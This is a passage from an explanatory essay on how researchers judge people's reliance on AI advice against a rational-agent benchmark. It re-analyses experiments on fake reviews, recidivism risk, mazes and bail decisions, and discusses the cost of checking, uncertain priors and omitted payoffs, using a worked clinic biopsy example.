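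A designer following this analysis would help people recognise when the AI is likely to be right, rather than lower their trust in it generally. Guo and colleagues suggest explanations designed for this purpose, in place of the usual ones that describe which inputs produced the AI's answer. The exact size of the discrimination loss depends on how finely the ideal agent is assumed to distinguish between questions, but they found the same pattern with a coarser agent.

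The second experiment turned out to be a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, a task at which their AI was right 87% of the time. Each group had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each. Accuracy rose as people saw more from the AI:

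| What people saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The AI's label | 61.9% |
| The label and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| The label and a heatmap of the most influential words | 72.5% |
| The label and a statement that the AI is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Lai and Tan saw a trade-off between performance and human agency, because people did better the more strongly the machine influenced them. They thought explanations could reduce this trade-off. The heatmap worked nearly as well as the accuracy statement, without explicitly showing people how good the machine was.

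Yet a person who accepted every label would have been right 87% of the time. Guo and colleagues found that this baseline was higher than people's performance in every group that saw the AI's labels, and higher than the best score possible at those groups' actual reliance levels. The benchmark was only slightly above the baseline because people's own judgements added little to the AI's. No explanation could therefore have produced much of a gain over the AI alone. Hullman and colleagues recommend simulating an ideal agent before recruiting participants, which can reveal this kind of problem.

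The two losses are also hard to interpret when the gap between baseline and benchmark is small. If the benchmark were 89%, for instance, just 2 percentage points above the baseline, a person with 72.5% accuracy would have a total loss of 16.5 / 2 = 8.25. Reporting the percentage points lost is clearer in such cases.

Guo and colleagues found that reliance loss was similar for the heatmap and the accuracy statement, but people who saw the statement had a lower discrimination loss. The researchers presume that people learned something from the statement about how the AI's labels relate to the truth, which they didn't learn from the heatmap. This conjecture is slightly puzzling, because an accuracy figure that is the same for every review can't help anyone tell which labels to doubt.

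The third experiment concerned when people should see the advice. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, showed lay people short profiles of offenders from Pennsylvania. For each offender, participants estimated the probability of re-arrest within three years and made a yes-or-no prediction. One group saw a risk tool's estimate from the start, while the other answered first, then saw the estimate and could revise. Earlier research on anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees, suggested that the first group would rely more on the tool.

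Fogliato and colleagues found no sign of this. The revised probabilities of the people who answered first were closer to the tool's than the other group's were, and the two groups performed almost equally well. Participants' probabilities were also a poor guide to their yes-or-no predictions, as they often predicted a re-arrest while putting its chance well below 50%.

Guo and colleagues dispute that the order made no difference. The two groups scored equally, but the baseline was slightly higher for the group that saw the estimate from the start, so the people who answered first came closer to what was possible. They also had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first may therefore help people follow advice about as often as they should, without helping them choose when to follow it.

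This result is less secure than the one for the LSAT questions. Guo and colleagues repeat the analysis with a coarser ideal agent in an appendix. They write there that the anchoring condition improved the reliance loss, which seems to be the opposite of their main finding, but also that all their conclusions held. The formulas are also a poor fit for the probability task, because they assume that people end up with either their own answer or the AI's. Someone who thinks 30% and sees 50% can settle on 40%, and a compromise sometimes scores better than either number. Guo and colleagues list this as a limitation.

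They also report that people were better at giving probabilities than at predicting yes or no. Much of that difference may come from the scoring. Both kinds of answer earned 1 − (answer − outcome)², with yes counting as 1 and no as 0. About 42% of the offenders were re-arrested. Someone who knew only this and answered 42% every time would average about 0.76, while someone who always answered no would average 0.58. A more telling result is that people with the tool gave better probabilities than people without it, but did no better on the yes-or-no question.

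### What an explanation is worth

Reliance loss and discrimination loss describe how people used the AI's advice, but they can't show whether an explanation contained anything useful. *Explanations are a Means to an End*, a later paper by Guo, Hullman and Berk Ustun, therefore defines three values for an explanation. In the formulas, R( ) is the expected payoff of an ideal agent who sees only what is in the brackets.

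- The theoretic value is R(whole case) − R(nothing). It is the most that an ideal agent could gain from the details of the case.
- The human-complementary value is R(whole case) − R(people's decisions). The decisions are those that people make without the explanation, and the ideal agent treats them as a signal. The difference is the useful information that people aren't yet using.
- The behavioural value is people's average payoff with the explanation minus their average payoff without it.

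The theoretic value is the same for every explanation of the same problem. An ideal agent who already has the case and the AI's output gains nothing from an explanation computed from them, so the explanation can at most help people use the information in the case better.

The first two values can be very different, as the clinic example shows. Suppose the flag and the written notes are the only information about a patient. An ideal agent with both has a loss of 206, and one with neither has a loss of 800, so the theoretic value is 594. But a doctor who already follows every flag has a loss of 240, so the human-complementary value for this doctor is only 34. An explanation that just justified the flag would contribute none of that 34. If an explanation led the doctor to read the notes and overrule the right 34 flags, its behavioural value would be 34.

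Researchers can estimate how much of the missing information an explanation contains by itself. They give the ideal agent people's decisions plus the explanation and measure how much the agent's payoff improves. In a demonstration with chest X-rays, the improvement was small for all four explanations. Two showed similar cases, and two showed the influence of each input. The human decisions came from rules applied to radiologists' reports, so the demonstration illustrates the method more than it tests real doctors.

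The behavioural value can exceed the theoretic value only if people without the explanation do worse than someone who ignores the case and acts on the prior alone. Researchers should then question the task, because telling people the prior might have helped them as much as the explanation did.

This framework conflicts with Fok and Weld's view that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the AI's answer. A doctor who learns that the AI is often unreliable still can't verify its answer about the current patient, but may decide better by giving more weight to the notes. On the decision-theoretic account, verifiability matters only when the explanation itself reveals the true state.

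The two experiments that the same paper re-analyses are Lai and Tan's, with the fake reviews, and another of Bansal and colleagues' tasks, in which people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. These are the behavioural values in percentage points of accuracy:

| Task | Explanation | Behavioural value | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Heatmap | 10 | 7 to 13 |
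| Fake hotel reviews | Similar reviews | 8 | 4 to 11 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Random heatmap | 7 | 3 to 10 |
| Sentiment of book reviews | Four types | 0 to 1 | All within −1 to 2 |
| Sentiment of beer reviews | Four types | −2 to 0 | All within −3 to 1 |

For sentiment, the framework would have predicted the disappointing result. People are good at this task without help, and they were 82% accurate on the beer reviews in Bansal and colleagues' main study. Only one type of explanation, highlighting the words behind the AI's preferred label, contained useful information that people's own decisions lacked, and only for book reviews. On the beer reviews, highlighting evidence for both labels lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

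There was much more room to improve people's decisions about the hotel reviews. Without an explanation, their decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretical value. The heatmaps and similar reviews by themselves contained between 26% and 39% of the information that people were missing. Knowing this before an experiment would help researchers choose a task where explanations could improve decisions.

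However, the two tasks also had different control groups. Bansal and colleagues' control group saw the AI's recommendation with its confidence. For the hotel reviews, the control group saw the AI's label but nothing about how reliable it was. Lai and Tan's original figures fit this, since 72.5% with the heatmap is 10.6 points above the 61.9% for the label alone, and 69.7% with the similar reviews is 7.8 points above it. The gains would have been about twice as large compared with people who had no AI. The accuracy statement alone added 12.7 points, more than any explanation did, so the explanations would have shown no gain over a control group that saw that statement.

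The random heatmap result is the hardest to reconcile with treating a behavioural value as a sign of understanding. The heatmap highlighted ten words picked at random, and people saw it only together with the AI's label. Even so, it raised accuracy by about 7 points over the label alone, to roughly 69%.

The likely reason is that it made people follow the AI more. Lai and Tan report that participants with random heatmaps agreed with the AI 73.4% of the time. If someone accepted an 87% accurate label in a random 73.4% of cases and chose the opposite in the rest, they would be right

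0.734 × 0.87 + 0.266 × 0.13 ≈ 67%

of the time, which is close to what happened. With genuine heatmaps people agreed 78.7% of the time, and the same calculation gives 71%, against an actual 72.5%. Lai and Tan take the higher agreement as evidence that people found real information in the genuine highlights. Perhaps they did, but the extra agreement would have raised accuracy by about four points even if people had spread it over the reviews at random. That is enough to account for the whole advantage of the genuine heatmaps over the random ones.

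By the rational-agent standard, the random highlights did improve decisions, because people were following a very good AI too rarely and the highlights made them follow it more often. But the highlights would presumably have had the same effect with a worse AI. In a further test, Lai and Tan told some participants that the AI was only 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss on this task. Those participants followed it more often than people who were told nothing about its accuracy.

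## The case for a standard that counts limited time and attention

Lai and Tan's random highlights contained no information about whether a review was fake, so an ideal agent would have ignored them. Even a good explanation adds nothing for an ideal agent if the case and the AI's prediction fully determine it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* proves this with a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell about comparing sources of information, but the steps are simple:

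1. The explanation is a fixed function of the case and the prediction, so anyone who has both could in principle work it out.
2. For a given case and prediction, the explanation is therefore the same whether the patient is ill or healthy. Seeing it can't change the probability of illness.
3. With the same probability, the agent chooses the same action and expects the same payoff.

In symbols, R(case, prediction, explanation) = R(case, prediction). The prediction is also redundant if the agent sees everything the AI saw. The flag in the clinic helped the ideal agent only because that agent had no scan.

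The result doesn't apply when the explanation draws on something the person can't see. For example, a doctor who gets the AI's flag but not the scan can learn something from a highlighted patch of the scan. Similar cases from the hospital's records give an ideal agent no new information, because it already knows how cases and outcomes are related, but a real doctor might learn from them.

Showing explanations to people therefore "assumes irrationality", as the paper puts it. That is a harsh word for the limited agents in its appendix:

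- A *misinformed* agent works from a blurred version of the case, like a doctor who skims the notes at the end of a shift. An explanation helps this agent if it takes less effort to use than the case itself.
- A *misoptimizing* agent has the right probabilities but chooses unreliably, perhaps for lack of time. An explanation can help by showing how likely the AI's answer is to be right.
- An *uninformed* agent knows neither how cases relate to illness nor how often the AI is right. A heatmap is no use to this agent, who has nothing to compare it with. A direct statement that 53% of flagged patients are ill would be.

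Many participants in experiments may be close to uninformed. That would fit Lai and Tan's finding that a plain statement of the AI's accuracy helped people more than any explanation did.

Critics of the rational-agent benchmark think a standard for people should start from limits such as those on time and attention. Their three separate objections are that thinking takes time and effort, that a rule should be judged by its results where people use it, and that the axioms behind the benchmark may not apply when nobody knows the possible states of the world or their probabilities.

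### The cost of thinking

In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon proposed that people search until they find an option that is good enough and then stop, a strategy now called satisficing. Simon later distinguished between judging a choice by its result and judging the procedure that led to it. Resource rationality, which the psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, brings back an optimum, but over ways of thinking. The best strategy is the one with the highest value of

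expected payoff − cost of time and computation.

By this standard, a habit that looks like a bias may be the best use of limited time and attention. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) recommend resource rationality as a unifying account of cognitive biases. They object to models that treat people as ideal agents plus random noise, because people depart from the ideal systematically.

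Could a clever enough procedure avoid the cost? Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, proves that no procedure can do so in general. Liu's decision-maker knows the states, actions, payoffs and prior, and has a full description of the process that produces the signals, such as an AI's code. What's missing is a table like the clinic's, which shows how often each signal occurs in each state. Liu asks whether a single procedure could turn any such description and signal into a good action in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The answer depends on what the procedure has to guarantee:

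| Guarantee | When a fast procedure exists |
|---|---|
| The best action after every signal | Only if one action is best in every state |
| A fixed share of the best payoff after every signal | Only if one fixed action already guarantees that share |
| A fixed share of the best payoff on average | Only if the best action under the prior already guarantees that share |

A fast procedure can't guarantee more than a person could get by ignoring the signal. The results rest on standard assumptions in complexity theory, such as P ≠ NP. For guarantees that cover every signal, the problem remains hard even with only two possible signals.

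Liu also proves that if the number of possible signals is limited, a procedure can, with high probability, get as close as one likes to the best average payoff, short of matching it exactly. The procedure simulates the process many times in each state, counts the signals, and chooses the action that the counts favor.

These worst-case theorems show that no fast procedure handles every process, and Liu says that particular processes may be easy. The clinic's process is easy because the table reduces it to one division. Even without the table, a doctor could run the AI on a few hundred past patients with known diagnoses. Rough counts would be enough, because 53% and 3% are both far from the 20% threshold. So the theorems are a good defense of someone who has to reason from an AI's code, but not of a participant who was told the frequencies.

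### Rules that suit their environment

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that the accuracy of a rule of thumb depends on the environment in which it is used, an idea he calls ecological rationality. Baigelenov, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Are Cognitive Biases as Important as they Seem for Data Visualization?*, think visualization research has neglected this idea. Of 112 visualization papers on cognitive bias, they classed 71 as largely negative about human judgement and three as balanced. They add that when people deviate from a normative model, the problem may be that the model doesn't fit the task.

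The rule "biopsy every flagged patient" works well in the clinic, where its loss is 240, against 800 for ignoring the AI. But with the same AI, the rule does worse than ordering no biopsies in a screening programme where only 20 of 1,000 people are ill. The AI flags 18 of them and 196 healthy people, so the rule's loss is 196 + 4 × 2 = 204, compared with 80 for ordering no biopsies.

An ideal agent would switch rules too, so the two standards often lead to the same choice. But the rational-agent benchmark measures how far a rule falls short of the best possible use of the information, while ecological rationality compares rules that people could follow.

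Gigerenzer's more surprising claim is that simple rules sometimes beat complex calculation. By definition, no rule can beat an ideal agent who knows the information structure. But someone who must estimate that structure from a few cases may mistake chance patterns for real ones, and a simple rule is less prone to this error. Researchers face the same problem when they estimate the benchmark from data, which is why *Explanations are a Means to an End* groups similar cases together.

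### When nobody knows the probabilities

Leonard Savage, whose axioms support the benchmark, thought they suited "small worlds", in which a person can list the relevant states and consequences in advance. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he found it ridiculous to apply the proverb "look before you leap" to a whole life by foreseeing and planning for every contingency.

Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler took the doubt further in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (2009). Suppose the clinic buys a second AI with no track record. A doctor might estimate that a patient flagged by either AI has about a one-in-two chance of being ill. The first estimate rests on 340 flagged patients, while the second is a guess. Savage's axioms require the doctor to act on both estimates in the same way. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler argue that choosing a prior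 without evidence is arbitrary, and that admitting to having none can be more rational. They think rationality requires both justification and consistency, which sometimes have to be traded off against each other. They also find the axioms more compelling when the states are naturally given, like ill and healthy, than when a theorist has constructed them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. They argue that rational agents needn't maximise expected utility at all, partly because people may hold values that they can't put on a common scale.

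Most experiments on AI advice are small worlds in which the researcher picks the cases, knows the answers and sets the pay, so this objection matters little there. It matters more after a clinic starts using an AI, when the patients or the software may change. A researcher with enough records could still calculate what an ideal agent would have achieved, but it would be unfair to call a doctor using an untested AI irrational for falling short of that.

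### A check that costs 0.2

The objection that thinking takes time and attention is the easiest of the three to quantify. Suppose the clinic's doctor can order an extra test that always reveals whether a patient is ill. The test carries a penalty of 0.2, a fifth of the penalty for a needless biopsy.

| Whom the doctor checks | Checks | Needless biopsies | Missed illnesses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
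| Nobody | 0 | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Flagged patients | 68 | 0 | 80 | 148 |
| Cleared patients | 132 | 160 | 0 | 292 |
| Everyone | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

The best policy is to check only the flagged patients. Following a flag without a check leads to an average loss of 160 / 340 = 0.47, which is more than the 0.2 lost by checking. For a clearance, the average loss is only 80 / 660 = 0.12, so a check isn't worthwhile.

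Under this policy, the doctor still accepts 20 wrong clearances, and grading by outcome would label each one as over-reliance. A doctor who checked everyone would avoid those labels but have a total loss 52 higher.

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) makes the same point with simulated agents who can solve a task themselves, accept the AI's answer, or spend effort verifying it. If the AI is right 80% of the time, partly right 10% and wrong 10%, accepting its answer unchecked may be the best choice. In that case, an agent who does so loses nothing compared with the best policy, but still has a measured over-reliance of 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.15. Over-reliance and loss can also rank situations differently. In the simulations, over-reliance was highest for a poor AI on hard tasks (0.28, against 0.12 for a good AI), but the loss compared with the best action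 was larger with the good AI (0.44 against 0.17).

Effort can also make it worthwhile to follow an AI that is less accurate than the person. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) derives the condition for accepting its advice:

P(AI right) ≥ P(person right) − λ / (γ + β),

where λ is the effort of solving the task, γ the reward for a right answer and β the penalty for a wrong one. If the reward and the penalty are both 1 and the effort is worth 0.2, a person should accept advice from an AI that is up to ten percentage points less accurate.

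The paper calls this over-reliance, though a rational person with perfect information would do it. Under resource rationality, it would count as good judgement. The disagreement depends on whose payoff counts. If a check costs the hospital 0.2 but feels like 0.5 to a tired doctor, the doctor's own payoff is highest when they check nobody. The hospital and its patients would then bear a cost of 240 instead of 148. The doctor's effort is real, but an employer or a patient has little reason to accept the doctor's own valuation of it.

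### What people do when checking gets easier

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested whether people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer. In five experiments, 731 online workers had to identify which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's path, either highlighted on the maze or written as a list of turns. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

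The researchers varied the effort needed to solve a maze by using grids of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 squares. They measured over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. The effects below are coefficients from a statistical model, not percentages, and a positive coefficient means less over-reliance.

| Comparison | Maze | Reduction in over-reliance | 95% credible interval |
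|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path instead of suggestion alone | Easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Highlighted path instead of suggestion alone | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Highlighted path instead of suggestion alone | Hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Highlighted path instead of written path | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Highlighted path instead of written path | Hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
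| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent per maze | Hard | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

Highlights helped clearly only when the maze was hard to solve alone. Written paths, which take about as much work to follow as solving the maze, were no better than no explanation. In a small follow-up, the highlight turned blue where the path crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong suggestion.

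The last experiment measured how many credits people would give up for an explanation. Participants chose between a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and a maze with an explanation for fewer. The researchers adjusted the lower offer over five choices to find the amount at which participants valued the two options equally. On medium mazes, people gave up about 19 more credits, worth roughly two cents, for an explanation that highlighted the path than for a written one.

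These results make it hard to see over-reliance as a fixed flaw in human thinking, but they don't show that people check the right amount. Participants earned $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. If an AI is right 80% of the time and each maze pays a 50-cent bonus, a perfect check adds at most 10 cents to the expected bonus. At that rate, it would justify 30 seconds of work. With a 1-cent bonus, it would justify less than one second. The follow-up with blue highlights paid no bonus, yet people still rejected every wrong suggestion. They evidently cared about something besides money, and a few said they enjoyed the mazes.

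Vasconcelos and colleagues think the effort of checking also explains earlier disappointing results with explanations. On their account, judging the sentiment of a review is so easy that no explanation saves any work, while assessing the arguments for the LSAT questions took as much effort as answering the questions. This is plausible, but they didn't measure effort in those experiments. Helena Vasconcelos said in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) that developers have few techniques that make checking much easier than doing the task by hand, and suggested that "maybe we need to build some".

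### Checking the output of language models

People who use language models describe similar trade-offs. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify a model's output, 51% said they do so selectively, and 11% said they never do. A quarter said they based this decision on the likely consequences of an error. These are self-reports, which may differ from what participants actually do.

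Real checks are also less reliable than the clinic's perfect test. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool while working with a chatbot, but many still relied on its wrong answers. Some of them checked an answer by asking the same chatbot again, which takes time and provides little independent evidence.

How an interface presents a model's uncertainty can change how much people check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested this in an experiment where participants could choose to follow links and search the web. One way of showing uncertainty led people to check less when the model was right than when it was wrong. Under a standard that counts limited time and attention, that is where they should save effort. With another display, a participant said they didn't check because the tool seemed to have summarised all the key information.

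*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) measures whether a model's justifications help people tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and concludes that improving the justifications requires outside information suited to the subject. This fits the redundancy result, since a justification needs outside information to add anything to the case and the prediction.

None of these findings shows whether people checked too much or too little, because that depends on how much time and attention checking took. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) avoids this problem by setting a fee for checking. Language models made the decisions and could pay to test an imperfect partner before relying on it. Testing was worth the fee in 42 of 74 scenarios but not in the other 32. One Gemini model paid for a test in 26 of those 32, and a Sonnet model did so in 29. Across all the models, 61 of the 108 unnecessary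 tests would have been worthless even if they had been free. The models also skipped some tests that were worth the fee.

### Putting the cost into the payoff

Defenders of the rational-agent benchmark can reply that decision theory can already account for limited time and attention. A researcher can add "check, then decide" to the list of actions and subtract 0.2 from the payoff whenever the doctor chooses it. The clinic's benchmark is then 148, and the doctor who accepts 20 wrong clearances meets it exactly.

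The same reasoning explains how a redundant explanation can be valuable. If an explanation halves the effort of a check to 0.1, the best policy is to check everyone, for a total of 100. The explanation lowers the total by 48 without adding any information about who is ill.

But if researchers can freely choose the penalty for time and attention, they can excuse almost any behaviour. Checking every patient is best if the penalty per check is below 0.12, checking only flagged patients is best between 0.12 and 0.47, and checking nobody is best above 0.47. Even never looking at the AI's output is optimal if the penalty for looking is above 0.56 per patient.

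Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a more general version of this problem. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that we can't separate what people want from how well they pursue it by looking at behaviour alone, even if we favour simpler explanations. The same choices could come from someone trying to satisfy their preferences or someone trying to frustrate them.

The maze experiments show how registering predictions in advance can limit this flexibility, and how explaining failed predictions afterward can bring it back. Vasconcelos and colleagues registered most of their predictions in advance, and two of them failed. Highlights didn't clearly reduce over-reliance on the AI in medium mazes, and in hard mazes their effect didn't clearly depend on how much people like demanding thinking. The researchers then suggested that the medium mazes may not have been hard enough to show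 the first effect, and that the hard ones may have been too hard to show the second. Both suggestions may be true, but researchers could use similar reasoning to explain away almost any failed prediction.

A stricter test would first measure how burdensome checking is, then predict how much people should check. The choices between credits and explanations are one way to measure this burden. Another is to pay people by the task, so that time spent checking reduces what they can earn. *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, a trial registered to run from August to October 2026, pays a fixed amount for each correct answer in an object-counting task and varies the penalty for mistakes.

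Deciding whether to check takes thought, and so does deciding how long to think about that. Researchers can avoid this regress by applying the standard to a doctor's habits from the outside, without expecting the doctor to do the calculation for each patient. If they find that the time and attention a check takes are equivalent to a loss of 0.2, a doctor who checks nobody loses 92 more than they would with a better habit. The remaining loss of 148 isn't the doctor's fault, and only a less demanding check or better information could reduce it.

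## How assumed priors, payoffs and information move the benchmark

A doctor at the clinic sees a flag and decides against a biopsy. On the clinic's numbers this is a mistake, because a flagged patient has a 53% chance of being ill and a biopsy is worthwhile above 20%. But that verdict depends on how common the illness is, what each kind of error costs, and what the doctor knows about the patient. Changing any one of these can reverse it:

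| Assumption | Chance of illness after a flag | Biopsy worthwhile above | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original clinic | 53% | 20% | Biopsy |
| Only 2% of patients are ill | 8% | 20% | No biopsy |
| A needless biopsy costs twice as much as a missed illness | 53% | 67% | No biopsy |
| The doctor has independent evidence that is five times likelier in health than in illness | 18% | 20% | No biopsy |

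The 2% case is the screening programme from the previous section, where 18 of the 214 flagged people are ill. The 67% threshold follows from assigning a loss of 1 to a missed illness and 2 to a needless biopsy. If the probability of illness is p, the expected loss is p without a biopsy and 2(1 − p) with one, and the two are equal when p is two thirds.

The flag alone puts the odds of illness at 180 to 160. The doctor's own evidence divides the 180 by five, which leaves odds of 36 to 160, or a probability of about 18%. Dividing by five is valid only if the evidence is independent of the flag among ill patients and among healthy ones. If a smooth border reassures the doctor, but the AI has already taken the border into account, the doctor is counting the same evidence twice.

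A researcher who assumed the original clinic would record under-reliance in all three variants, although refusing the biopsy was the best decision each time.

The verdict doesn't depend on the researcher's figures being precise. With everything else unchanged, following the AI is the best policy as long as between 5% and 67% of patients are ill. It is also best if a missed illness is anywhere from 0.9 to 32 times as bad as a needless biopsy. But moderate errors in both figures can together change the verdict. If 10% of patients are ill and a missed illness is 1.5 times as bad as a needless biopsy, the chance of illness after a flag is 33% and the threshold is 40%, so the doctor should ignore the flag. Either change alone would leave the flag worth following.

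Changing the assumptions affects the possible gain from the AI more than it affects the best decision. If 10% of patients are ill and the original costs apply, the doctor should still follow every flag, but doing so saves 180 instead of 560.

### Priors that participants never learned

A clinic can look up how common an illness is among its patients. Participants in an experiment mostly have to rely on what the researchers tell them, and it often isn't enough. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, the published version of their paper on decision problems, examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from computing conferences between 2018 and 2021. Seven studied only perceptions or matters of taste, such as music recommendations. The other 39 all drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Hullman and colleagues checked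 whether participants in those 39 had enough information to work out the best response:

| Enough information? | Studies |
|---|---|
| Yes, in every condition | 7 |
| Yes, in some conditions | 3 |
| No | 25 |
| Unclear | 4 |

Only 10 of the 39 studies gave participants enough information in at least one condition. Hullman and colleagues say that, at best, over 70% of the studies gave participants no opportunity to do well by the researchers' own standard. That figure counts the four unclear studies as failures. If all four were adequate, the share would be 64%. Two members of the team divided the studies between them and discussed the difficult ones, so a single person judged many of the easier cases.

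The missing information was sometimes the prior. In one version of an invented flight-booking study, participants lose 50 cents for each mistake. They know that the AI is right 80% of the time but not how often flights are late. Suppose the AI correctly classifies 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are late, a prediction of a delay has an 80% chance of being right, and the participant should turn the flight down. If only one flight in ten is late, the chance is 31%, and the participant should book it. The AI also shows its "confidence". Participants could decide without the prior if they knew that this was the chance of the particular prediction being right, but the instructions don't include this.

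In the example, people who saw explanations followed wrong advice more often, and the researchers conclude that explanations promote over-reliance. But they can't call this over-reliance, because they never gave participants what they needed to work out how much to rely on the advice.

Some studies gave participants enough information, but it was wrong. Most often, participants learned how accurate the AI had been on earlier test cases, which differed from its accuracy on the cases they saw. Participants who get feedback after each answer will notice the discrepancy, and an ideal agent would also revise its beliefs, so the benchmark for the last case differs from the benchmark for the first.

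Scoring was another weakness, since only 7 of the 39 studies judged people's answers by the same rule used to pay them. Some set up a careful payment scheme but then reported plain accuracy, implicitly comparing people with a score of 100% that they could not have reached.

Researchers can make the benchmark fair by telling participants the whole problem, including the possible states, the actions, the scoring rule and enough about past cases to form a prior. They can also show solved examples, present probabilities as frequencies, and ask people what they believe before the trials begin. But this removes a mistake that people may make outside the laboratory. A doctor who has to learn from experience how common an illness is may get it badly wrong, and researchers can't observe that error if they give participants the figure.

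A fully specified task may not resemble the real one. In Hullman and colleagues' hypothetical study of election forecasts, charging participants 25 cents to vote and explaining how the outcome is simulated would make never voting the best response. Real people vote for reasons the payment scheme leaves out, such as wanting to feel like good citizens. Researchers might therefore prefer to leave the value of voting vague, hoping that participants will act on their real motives.

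Hullman and colleagues reply that there is little reason to expect those motives to carry over into an experiment, and that a vague task only makes participants guess at different goals. They are right that vagueness doesn't make a study realistic, but neither does precision, and they accept that extrapolating from an experiment to the real world "will always be a leap of faith". An experiment with stated payoffs shows how well people pursue those payoffs, but not whether real voters or doctors have the same ones.

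### Payoffs that researchers leave out

Experimenters can set the payoffs by paying for results, but researchers studying a court or a hospital have to work out what the decision-maker was trying to achieve. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues faced this problem in 2018, when they compared the bail decisions of New York City judges with an algorithm's predictions. They used the term *omitted-payoff bias* for the error of judging decisions by one outcome when the decision-maker also cares about another. For example, a judge might release a risky defendant because he is the only carer for two small children. A researcher who looked only at missed court dates would blame the judge for a bad prediction, although the judge may have estimated the risk accurately.

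According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, Kleinberg and colleagues reduced the problem by studying decisions where the law let judges consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. A judge may still care about things the law excludes.

Payoffs can also vary from case to case. *Explanations are a Means to an End* notes that doctors weigh a missed diagnosis differently for younger and older patients. Suppose a missed illness is four times as bad as a needless biopsy for a young patient, but only half as bad for a very old and frail one. The doctor should biopsy the young patients whom the AI flags but not the frail ones. If a researcher used the four-to-one ratio for everyone, the doctor would seem to trust the AI about young patients and distrust it about old ones.

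Advice can itself change the payoffs. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a person who suffers an extra personal cost for errors made against the AI's recommendation. In the clinic, let c₁ be the cost of a needless biopsy, c₂ the cost of a missed illness, and Δ the extra cost to a doctor who misses an illness that the AI flagged. For a flagged patient, the doctor will order a biopsy if the chance of illness is above

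c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ).

With the clinic's costs of 1 and 4 and no extra penalty, this is 20%, as before. If the extra penalty Δ is 4, it falls to 1/9, or about 11%.

For the patient whose chance of illness is 18% once the doctor's own evidence is included, the hospital's costs favor no biopsy, with an expected loss of 0.73 against 0.82 for a biopsy. But 18% is above the doctor's personal threshold of 11%, so the doctor orders the biopsy and the private evidence does not change the decision. This counts as over-reliance under the hospital's payoffs, even though it is the best response under the doctor's own.

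McLaughlin and Spiess offer two reasons for the extra loss. A doctor who overrules the AI may face an audit or a backlash, or may treat the recommendation as a reference point and feel losses relative to it more strongly than gains. Both lower the threshold in the same way, but the first comes from the doctor's circumstances and the second from the doctor's psychology. If the hospital punishes doctors for overruling the AI, teaching them about probability won't help, and the hospital would have to change the penalty. A doctor who faces no penalty but dreads being wrong after going against advice is closer to having a bias.

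McLaughlin and Spiess suggest changing the AI instead. If people are reluctant to overrule a recommendation of the safe option, the AI should recommend that option less often. It can also give no recommendation when it is least certain, so that people use their own information.

Some evidence of this effect comes from real courts. Kentucky judges already saw each defendant's predicted risk. In June 2011, they also began to receive recommendations not to require money bail, but only for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. The predictions stayed the same, so a judge who used the algorithm only for information about risk had no reason to decide differently. Yet *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) found that the recommendations made lenient decisions about 50% more common, a rise of 10 to 15 percentage points.

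Albright suggests that a lenient recommendation shifts part of the blame for a later rearrest from judges to the legislature. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, perhaps because it protected them less politically, and this widened the racial gap among defendants with identical risk scores. The results fit this explanation well, but they don't measure blame directly. Some judges may have adopted the recommendation as a convenient default.

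Researchers who aren't sure of the payoffs can test a whole class of them. In a choice between two actions, the payoffs determine the probability at which a person should switch from one to the other. *Explanations are a Means to an End* proposes calculating a signal's value at every such threshold from 0 to 1. If one signal is at least as good as another at every threshold, it is at least as good for any payoffs.

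Often neither signal wins everywhere. Suppose the clinic could replace its AI with one that flags only 70% of the ill but just 5% of the healthy. The new AI would miss 60 ill patients and flag 40 healthy ones. If a needless biopsy costs 1, the total losses from following each AI are:

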